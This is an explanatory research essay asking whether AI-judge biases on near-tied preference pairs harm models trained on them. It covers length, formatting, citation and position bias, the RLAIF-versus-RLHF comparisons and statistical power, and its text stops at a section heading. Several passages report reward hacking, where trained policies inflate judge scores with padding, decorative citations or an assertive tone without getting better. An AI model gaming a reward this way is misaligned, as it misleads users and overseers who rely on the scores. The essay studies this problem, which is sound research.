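# Does AI Judge Bias on Near-Tied Answers Harm the Models Trained on Its Labels?

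## What decides an AI judge's label when two answers are almost equally good?

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores the answers of other language models. Developers use judges for benchmarks and for training. In training, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and another model, called the policy, learns from that label. Human raters originally provided these labels, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the version that uses an AI judge is called RLAIF.

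Many AI judges favour answers that are longer, neatly formatted or more confident in tone. A consistent preference for a feature other than quality is called a judge bias. This bias rarely changes the label when one answer is plainly better, but when the two are about equally good, there is little else to decide it. It is still unclear whether labels decided this way do meaningful harm to the model trained on them or have only a minor effect.

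### From a label to a trained model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label indicating which is better. A hard label marks one answer as better, while a soft label gives each answer a probability of being better, such as 62% and 38%.

In the older of the two main training methods, the developer first fits a reward model to a large collection of answer pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes this as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Fitting trains it to score the winning answer in each pair above the losing one. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as its output probabilities move away from those of the model it started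 as.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser. A frozen copy of the starting model restrains the policy, which must "justify" any deviation from that copy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Developers can also use DPO alongside a reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used its preference data for both.

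An AI judge can also assign rewards during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the group, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses it with rewards from an AI judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt, arranged them in a ring and had a judge compare neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. It also forced a ranking so that no group could end in a tie. Every group therefore provides a training signal, but sixteen equally good answers still get different rewards, based on something other than their quality.

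### What counts as a near-tie

A near-tie is a preference pair whose answers differ little in true quality, however different they look. Two clear explanations can be a near-tie even if one uses bullet points, the other uses paragraphs, and they share almost no sentences. Two medical answers are not a near-tie if they are identical except that one gives the dose as 5 milligrams and the other as 50.

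Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so they approximate it with human ratings, with a stronger judge, or by building pairs whose relative quality they control. The judge's own scores are a poor substitute. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so two thirds of the pairs tied. The same judge then compared answers side by side in 3,662 tied pairs where the reference standard rated one answer higher. It chose a side 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, so many of those ties came from coarse grading.

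Near-ties probably become more common as a policy improves, because both answers in a pair usually come from the policy and the gap between its best and worst samples narrows. The clearest evidence comes from *Llama 2* (2023), for which Meta collected over a million human comparisons in 14 batches. The share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply as newer versions of the model supplied the answers. Raters' choices on those pairs were also hard for a reward model to learn to predict. It matched the human label on 54.5% of them, where chance would give 50%, compared with 79.1% of the pairs with a "significantly better" answer.

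The gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers can also shrink when the policy judges itself. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Llama model that repeatedly wrote answers, scored them and trained on its own verdicts. The gap, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The answers also grew more alike in the model's internal representation, which may be why people confuse closeness in quality with closeness in content. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that fixing the chosen answers in advance does not stop the narrowing if the rejected ones still come from the current policy. Better prompts can narrow the gap too, because they improve the worst answers, from which the rejected one is taken, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues.

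A better policy tends to produce more near-ties, but developers can limit how many reach training. They can set harder prompts as the model improves, or pair the best of many samples with the worst. For Llama 3, Meta made prompts harder as the model improved and also discarded the closest pairs. Its raters graded each preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on the top two, "significantly better" and "better".

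### How a small bias decides a close call

The standard way to turn quality into a verdict is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a quality *q* and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(*q*A − *q*B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

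A bias adds a term inside the brackets. Suppose the judge favors longer answers, and let the quality gap be the longer answer's quality minus the shorter one's. The judge then picks the longer answer with probability σ(quality gap + bias). With a bias of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Quality gap (longer minus shorter) | Longer wins, no bias | Longer wins, bias 0.5 | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
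| 4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | +0.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | +4.3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | +8.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | +12.2 |
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 50.0% | +12.2 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 18.2% | +6.3 |

In every row, the bias multiplies the odds that the judge picks the longer answer by about 1.65. This changes one verdict in eight when the odds would otherwise be even, but has little effect when they already strongly favor one answer. In the row at −0.5, the bias exactly cancels a small but real advantage of the shorter answer.

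Many judges behave more like a threshold than the weighted coin described above. A judge that always reports its favourite picks the longer answer whenever the quality gap plus the bias is above zero. With a bias of 0.5, it therefore picks the longer answer in every exact tie and in every pair where the longer answer is worse by less than 0.5. In 1,000 exact ties, an unbiased coin would pick the longer answer about 500 times. Those labels are noise, since each one is arbitrary, but they favour no feature and tend to cancel out. The weighted coin would pick the longer answer about 622 times, and the threshold judge would pick it all 1,000 times.

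Real judges seem to behave more like a fixed threshold than a coin flip, though not on every pair. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave judges identical questions three times, with sampling randomness turned up, and most capable judges repeated their most common verdict more than 85% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used well-matched answers to 29 questions and asked two small OpenAI models for 50 verdicts on each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, but the figure was only 4% to 6% for the typical question and reached 56% for one. The order of the answers was also shuffled between trials, so some of the flipping may be an order effect rather than chance. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the scores were close, with an average gap of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale.

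### What judges do with tied pairs

The most studied bias is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first in the judge's prompt, or whichever comes second. Shi and colleagues measured it in 15 judges over more than 150,000 judgments, showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the same answer won. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each consistent on 82% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and Claude 3 Haiku on 57%. Consistency was high when one answering model was clearly better than the other and lowest when the two were evenly matched. Answer length had hardly any influence.

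This pattern is expected from the arithmetic, but it also results partly from how the quality gap was measured. Shi and colleagues inferred the gap from the judges' own win rates, and when a verdict flipped with the order of the answers, they counted it as half a win for each side. Many flips therefore move a pair of models closer to a 50% win rate, which makes the measured gap small regardless of how good the answers were.

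Pairs that are tied by construction avoid the problem. Soumik (2026), in a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*, wrote such pairs for 50 questions and allowed the judges to answer "tie". Since that was always the correct verdict, any consistent preference is bias. In the length pairs, one answer expanded the other to nearly three times its length on average, without adding facts. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no net preference and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

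| Judge | Style (markdown over prose) | Length (longer over shorter) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

These numbers are large compared with those in the worked example. If a judge never answered "tie", a score of +0.40 would mean a split of 70 to 30, or a bias of about 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and +0.76 would mean 88 to 12, a bias of about 2. If some verdicts were ties, the rest would be even more lopsided. The judges differ in the direction of their bias as well as its strength. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer, so not all AI judges prefer longer answers.

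Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the style pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on barely half, which suggests that the pairs were close to even for people. But the style scores vary with the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing, and headings and lists may well help a reader follow a calculation. Part of the measured bias could therefore be a sensible preference, at least for technical questions. The length scores were checked with 25 further pairs in which the longer answer really was more complete. Every judge recognised the more complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in content.

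Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, but this probably understates their bias on near-ties, because the test used identical texts, which are easy to call a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers, yet GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of pairs made of two similar answers from one model. Newer judges are better but still show position bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the MiniMax-M2.7 model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers traded places.

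Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran a comparable test on newer judges, using citations as the irrelevant feature. They added source titles and reference markers to an answer without adding any substance, and again allowed the verdict "tie". On one set of 200 questions, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A judge without the bias would have answered "tie" throughout, so even the figures near 50% indicate bias. Extra length could not account for the effect, which came mostly from the appearance of having sources.

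In the same experiment, which defined the quality gap independently of the judges' verdicts, the bias had less influence as the gap widened. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time when the two answers were equally good, and 50.5% of the time when the cited answer was slightly vaguer, though human annotators mostly called those pairs ties. When the cited answer left out a necessary reasoning step, GPT-5.5 chose the complete, uncited answer almost every time. When one answer was wrong, all three judges chose the correct one in at least 93% of cases.

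Stronger judges seem to lose some of these biases. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, compared 15 judges on factual answers with and without authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the estimated bias toward the elaborated answers was 1.78 for the small Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, the last from a single pool of 30 answers. The weaker judges rewarded apparent substance, while obvious padding counted against an answer. Together with GPT-5.5's preference for decorative citations, these results suggest that a capable judge can lose one bias and keep another, so a low score on a test for length bias is weak evidence about features that nobody tested.

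### Why swapping the order removes one bias and leaves the rest

A simple remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the algebra. If the judge adds a bonus *p* to whichever answer comes first, the quantity inside the brackets is gap + *p* when A comes first and gap − *p* when B does, so averaging the two leaves only the gap. Zheng and colleagues proposed a coarser rule, in which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders and any other result counts as a tie. They also noted that random ordering works over a large dataset, because the bonus then falls on each side equally often. The ring of comparisons in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also balances the bonus, by placing each answer once in each position.

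Swapping the order of two answers and averaging the results does not remove a length bias, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. Both orders give gap + bias, and so does their average. The same is true of biases toward a confident tone, a list of citations or a set of headings. Xu and colleagues tried the swap on five biased judges whose task was to find the five best answers out of 30. The judges found 61% of them both before and after the swap.

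The both-orders rule can even make labels look more reliable than they are. If two answers are exactly tied in quality and a threshold judge's bias toward longer answers is stronger than its bias toward the first position, the judge picks the longer answer in both orders. The pair then passes the consistency check as a clear preference.

Xu and colleagues prove that a developer cannot estimate a judge's length bias from comparisons alone, and so cannot subtract it, when each answer comes in only one length. If every long answer were better by some amount and the judge's length bias were lower by the same amount, the predicted verdicts would be the same. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how much of the judge's preference came from quality and how much from bias. Position bias can be estimated from comparisons because the same pair appears in both orders. Estimating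 length bias requires additional information, such as trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths. For their estimates of the 15 judges, Xu and colleagues used answers built so that elaboration and quality were unrelated. Where longer answers really are better, correcting for length without such information makes the judge's choices worse. On a set of news summaries whose human ratings rose with length, it cut the share of top summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

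A dataset of forced choices also doesn't show how many near-ties it contains. Zhang and colleagues show that any split between A and B is compatible with any share of ties below 100%. If the longer answer wins 62% of the labels, the pairs may all be tied and the judge mildly biased toward length, or the judge may be fair and the longer answers usually a little better.

Telling the judge to ignore presentation helps, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. Under the strictest prompt Zhao and colleagues tried, the judges stopped rewarding citations but also began calling ties when one answer was better. On pairs where one answer lacked a reasoning step, GPT-5.5 went from nearly always finding the better answer to finding it 2% of the time. A two-step procedure, which strips out the presentation and then compares what remains, restored the judges' ability to find the better answer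 but cost more than five times as much.

### What the two sides claim

Sceptics accept most of these measurements but doubt that they matter for training. They argue that policies trained on AI feedback are about as good as those trained on human feedback, that human raters have the same biases, and that near-ties have little effect on training. The opposing argument is that a bias, unlike noise, favours the same kind of answer in every close pair, so more data reinforces it, and that close pairs become more common as the policy improves.

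Some of the disagreement comes from the word "harm", which covers at least three outcomes. The most obvious is lower quality, meaning the policy gives worse answers than it would have given with better labels. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives weak evidence of this. It compares a policy trained on 5,000 pairs whose judged scores differed by one point with a policy trained on 5,000 pairs whose scores differed by three or more. In a test of instruction following, the first policy satisfied 80.9% of the constraints and the second 83.2%. The paper attributes the gap to judging errors on the close pairs, although a policy may also learn less from close pairs.

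A second outcome is that answers drift in style or confidence, becoming longer, more heavily formatted or more assured without becoming more correct. A third is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without improving the quality that the reward is meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking, measured by a stronger reference judge, in policies trained against judges that do not reason before scoring. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to both their training judge and the reference judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracks a similar gap between the score a policy trains on and a trusted score, and finds that it narrows when developers keep collecting new preference data and retrain the reward model on all the data collected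 so far.

Drift and lower quality can occur separately. If a policy's answers grow by a third but stay just as accurate, it has drifted without getting worse, at least for a reader who has time for the longer answers. Plain label noise can also lower quality without causing drift.

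## Does the parity of AI and human feedback show that judge bias is harmless?

Sceptics can argue from results instead of mathematics. If biased labels did real damage, policies trained on AI labels should lose to policies trained on human labels. In the best-known comparison, people liked the two about equally. On this view, how an AI judge settles close pairs makes no difference, because any damage from those labels is already included in that result.

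Recent work still cites the parity of AI and human feedback. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes the comparison as "validating AI feedback as a substitute", while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only that AI feedback can be competitive in some settings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also rely on the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and ask how an AI judge's bias affects learning. All three works base this on one experiment with models that are now several generations old.

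### The experiment behind the claim

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI and human feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The policy was an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 and the judge was the large version. For each task, they took an existing set of preference pairs with human labels and had the judge label the same pairs. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, and trained a policy against each. Human raters then ranked the answers of both policies and of a baseline, which was the same model before reinforcement learning. The raters could not declare ties.

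| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's agreement with held-out human labels, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| The same, helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| The same, harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

Raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to the human-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither rate differed significantly from an even split. The AI-feedback policy was significantly better on harmlessness. Raters marked each answer in the harmlessness test as harmful or harmless rather than ranking the answers, because so many were equally safe that ranking was difficult. They did not mark whether the answers were useful, so a policy could also have scored well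 by refusing more requests.

The lower half of the table shows that the reward models fitted to AI labels agreed less often with human preferences on every task, yet the policies trained on them did as well or better. Lee and colleagues also ran two side experiments that support the sceptic's case. In one, the extra-small model labelled the summaries itself. It agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large model, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. In the other, they dropped the reward model and had the extra-small judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, and raters preferred it to the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. If the judge's verdicts were harmful, training on them more directly should have made the policy worse.

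### How much bias reached the labels

Lee and colleagues labelled their data with more care than many developers do. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, averaged the two results, and kept the labels soft. Averaging over both orders mattered even for the large model, which favoured the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first.

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a length bias, but a soft label records the bias at its actual size. In an exact tie, the mildly biased judge from the previous section would give a soft label of 62% to 38%, while a hard label could record a win for the longer answer every time. (The section on near-ties and training weight covers how much this changes the training signal.) The experiment therefore tested a mild version of the problem, so parity is weaker evidence that bias is harmless in a pipeline that queries the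 judge once, in one order, and keeps only the winner.

Both policies still drifted toward longer summaries, averaging 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, against 132 for the baseline. To estimate how much of the preference came from length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted raters' choices from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to predict the win rates for answers of equal length. The win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback, which removed more than half of each policy's margin over an even split. On helpful dialogue, the correction lowered win rates by only two or three points.

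Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main comparison. After they corrected for length, neither policy improved meaningfully on the baseline there, so the parity between the two policies on this dataset is not evidence that judge bias is harmless.

Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The length correction also assumes that the regression has captured how length affects preference, and Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect.

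The researchers cleaned the summaries and screened the policies before raters saw any output. Summaries from both policies often ended in stray full stops or spaces, possibly a result of reward hacking, and the researchers removed these automatically so that raters could concentrate on the content. To choose which version of each policy to test, they took four versions with high rewards, had a language model estimate how often each beat the baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore also helped choose the human-feedback policy, and a version that had plainly gone wrong would probably not have reached the raters. These steps are sensible when building a good model, but they make the experiment less informative about what biased labels do when nobody is checking.

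Another result in the same paper counts against the sceptic. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the judge's instructions. The better instructions raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time (55% after length correction). If such a small improvement in the labels can visibly improve the policy, labels matter a good deal. The researchers warn that they compared only two policies and would need more experiments to draw general conclusions.

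This is hard to reconcile with the result for the extra-small judge. Its agreement was 15 points lower, yet the policy trained on its labels had a win rate over the baseline of 68% instead of 71%, and the two rates were the same, 59%, after length correction. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this. Overall agreement may also be a poor measure of what a policy learns from labels. The reward model fitted to the better labels agreed less with held-out human preferences than the other one did, 74.2% against 77.9%, although its policy won. So the accuracy gap in the table, which made parity seem so impressive, may have been a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

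The judge's agreement figures for summaries also do not cover near-ties, because the researchers calculated them only on pairs where the human rater expressed high confidence. Two sets of instructions could differ in agreement by two points on those pairs and by much more, or not at all, on near-ties.

### Damage that a tied result can miss

A rater who shares the judge's bias will not see the harm it does. Suppose that training on biased labels has made a policy's answers longer than a rival's and 0.4 worse on the Bradley–Terry scale. A rater with no length bias would prefer the damaged policy in 40% of comparisons, but a rater whose bias toward longer answers offsets the full 0.4 would prefer it in 50%, and the experiment would show parity.

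This could not have happened in quite the same way in the head-to-head comparison of summaries, because the two policies wrote summaries of nearly equal length. But both wrote longer summaries than the baseline. Comparing the policies with each other hides any change they share, and comparing either with the baseline lets raters count the extra length as quality. If human raters have the same biases as AI judges, which the next section examines, human feedback is a poor control for measuring the harm those biases do.

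A sceptic can fairly argue that models are supposed to serve people, so if human raters like longer summaries, calling the extra length harmful seems to overrule them. This argument works for some matters of taste, but less well for a confident tone or a decorative citation. Readers rely on these as signs of accuracy, but the signs may be false, and a rater who doesn't check the facts will also approve of them.

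The problem is worse when the evaluator is itself a model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the same model (GPT-4 or Claude) and the same prompt to label the training pairs and to judge the finished policies. They chose this setup to give AI feedback favourable conditions. A length bias cannot appear as harm in such a test, because a policy that learns to write longer answers gets a higher score.

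Unlike Lee's group, Sharma and colleagues had no policy trained on human labels. They compared AI feedback with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. AI feedback improved most models by more than ten points when the example answers came from the weaker GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4's own answers worked as well or better, even though the evaluation was tilted toward AI feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending this result to human feedback. It matters for the parity argument because a gain over a baseline depends heavily on how good the baseline was, so a policy that learns from badly flawed labels can still comfortably beat a weak baseline.

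*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives another reason to be careful about evaluators. It compared two ways of collecting feedback, rating answers individually and ranking them against each other. Ratings and rankings disagreed on 60% of comparisons for both humans and AI, and the choice of method strongly affected the trained models' evaluation results.

Even with perfect evaluators, parity would not show that the bias is harmless, because it reflects the combined effect of all the errors in each set of labels. Human labels contain mistakes, many of them label noise from people working quickly. An AI judge may make fewer of those mistakes but add a bias of its own, so the two policies could perform equally well even if the bias had done real damage. A developer choosing between human and AI labels can reasonably rely on parity, especially as Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels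 cost less than a tenth as much. But a developer deciding whether to fix the judge's bias learns very little from it, because that decision requires comparing the same judge with and without the bias.

Two policies can also score equally overall and have different faults. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented details where the AI-feedback policy did not. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with a question that was not in the original post. Raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the two policies' scores did not differ significantly, so these patterns remain impressions.

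### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

"Not significantly different from 50%" means that the experiment did not find a difference. How much that is worth depends on how large a difference it could have found. For a head-to-head test, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

n = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the true distance from an even split and *p* is the win rate, close to 0.5. The usual choices are *z*₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a distance of *d*. With these values the formula reduces to n ≈ 1.96 / *d*², or *d* ≈ 1.4 / √n.

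| Comparisons | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point |

Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of answers, each ranked by three raters. A single head-to-head test using all 2,000 could easily have missed a true split of 48 to 52, and would have detected one of 47 to 53 about four times in five. But they divided the sets among several rating sessions, so each test was smaller.

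We can estimate how much smaller from one of their own results. They report that the policy trained with the large judge had a win rate of 71% and the one trained with the extra-small judge had 68%, a difference with a p-value of 0.07. A three-point gap produces that p-value with about 1,500 ratings per policy, which would be 500 sets of answers with three raters each. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are rounded. Three ratings of the same answers provide less information than three independent comparisons, so the smallest difference such a test could reliably detect is somewhere between 3.6 and 6.3 points.

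A gap of a few points averaged over all prompts can hide a serious problem on some of them. If near-tie labels did harm on one prompt in five, the AI-feedback policy could lose 65 to 35 on those prompts, tie on the rest, and lose only 53 to 47 overall. The AI-feedback policy also scored 47% against the human-feedback policy on summaries after length correction. That test was too small to distinguish 47% from 50%, so its result is not evidence of either a loss or equality.

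Rating the same answers more often would not remove all the uncertainty. The standard recipe for AI feedback on summaries beat the baseline 67% of the time in the experiment on the judge's instructions, compared with 71% in the main comparison. After length correction, it did better in the instructions experiment, at 63% compared with 59%. Since results for the same recipe differed by four points between sessions, a two-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

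To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that difference. With 500 independent comparisons, an observed rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate of about 46% to 54%.

### Later comparisons

Newer work suggests that AI labels can match ordinary human labels and still fall short of careful human labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with DPO. The data were Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, from the same public sources that Lee's group used. The prompt told GPT-4o to choose a winner even when the answers seemed equal in quality, so near-ties received hard labels.

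They tested the original human labels and a modified version of them. To make the modified version, they fitted a reward model to all the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with the baseline's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Source of labels | Dialogue: wins over baseline | Summaries: wins over baseline |
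|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 56.4% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Corrected human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 prompts, a difference between two win rates has to be about 3 points to be reliably detectable. By that standard, GPT-4o matched the original human labels on both tasks. It also matched the corrected labels on summaries, but on dialogue the AI-labelled policy was 6.5 points behind.

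The dialogue result also shows how parity can mislead. GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels performed similarly because neither produced a policy that clearly beat the baseline. The corrected labels showed that the same pairs contained something worth learning, so the parity is not evidence that the judge's errors were harmless.

A reward model's corrections make labels more consistent with one another but not necessarily more accurate, and they could strengthen a bias that most of the human raters shared. The evaluator was also an AI model, although Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues took some precautions. They chose Claude because the labels came from a GPT model, and they told it to favour concise answers.

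They also built a mixed set of labels, starting with GPT-4o's and adding human labels for only 6% to 7% of pairs, mostly those where a reward model flagged GPT-4o's label as likely wrong. The human labels were again the corrected ones. A reward model trained on this mixed set then relabelled the whole dataset. The policy trained on the relabelled data beat the baseline 58.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries. GPT-4o's labels had therefore caused about nine points of avoidable loss on dialogue, even though they were as good as the original human labels. The experiment does not show how much of that loss came from bias and how much from ordinary mistakes.

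Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a similar pattern in reward models. They started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset and added more pairs, filtered in different ways. Filtering by a group of language models raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, they varied how the annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, and 3.2 when they also used search engines, ran code and consulted language models. The groups of pairs in that test could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own, so the 0.4-point gain from quick human judgement was hardly distinguishable from no gain.

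These scores are for reward models, and Lee's group found that higher reward-model scores went with worse final policies. The best annotators also had AI assistance, so the comparison is between quick and careful labelling. Still, this result is the most relevant of these to harder tasks, where an answer can look right and be wrong, because annotators had to look up factual claims and have code run. Summaries and short dialogues seldom require such checks, so parity on them is weak evidence of what happens when the judge cannot tell which of two plausible answers is correct.

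Some work on biased AI labels doesn't use labels from an AI judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that treating AI labels as unbiased can misalign a model, but they simulated such labels by reversing 40% of a reference set at random, which produces label noise rather than bias. The experiment does show that a model can usually beat its baseline even when wrong labels have made it worse. After restoring the correct label on a fifth of the pairs, they trained a small model to write positive film reviews. It beat its starting point 84% of the time, compared with 96% for the same model trained on the clean labels.

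The judges available in 2026 are far stronger than PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and some have much less of the bias toward empty elaboration that weaker models show. They would probably match ordinary human raters more easily than the judges in these experiments did, which would be a good reason to use them. But a strong judge's accuracy on clear pairs could produce the same parity even if its remaining biases still determined its labels on close pairs.

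## Do human raters have the same biases?

People also tend to favour long and confident answers. A sceptic could argue that an AI judge with these biases adds no new harm, because developers who use human labels already train on the same mistakes.

Even if human raters and AI judges favour the same features, an AI judge could favour them much more strongly. The two could also have the same average preference but differ in how consistently they apply it from pair to pair. If six raters in ten like lists and four dislike them, lists win 60% of their votes on tied pairs. A threshold judge with an equally mild preference for lists would pick the list every time.

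### People miss errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how people judge accuracy. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and included a control set with no style instructions. Two further sets varied how complex the language was. Separate groups of crowd workers rated quality, looked for errors and rated how assertive each answer sounded, producing 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. Since the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

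| Tone of the answer | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but raters reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. The raters had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the rise they found, from 12.5% to 24.6%, may be partly due to chance. The raters judged about five times as many answers and reported errors less often as the tone became more assertive, although nothing suggests that accuracy improved.

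Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. This alone doesn't show that people reward tone, since better answers may sound more assured. But factual errors had little influence on overall ratings. When the researchers used reports of ten kinds of error to predict the quality scores that other raters gave, refusing a request lowered the predicted score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

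Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this bias reaches trained models. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, gave answers that sounded more assertive than other models' answers with the same quality rating. Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive for its quality. The models differ in many other ways, and the researchers suggest repeating the test on models built from the same base model. If the result holds up, human labels can make a model sound more confident than the quality of its answers justifies, even without an AI judge.

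AI judges seem to make a similar mistake. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges deliberately flawed answers to rate. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowd workers'. An AI judge's neglect of facts may therefore be easier to correct than a crowd's, which counts in favour of AI labels if developers make the correction.

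### Length and formatting in human votes

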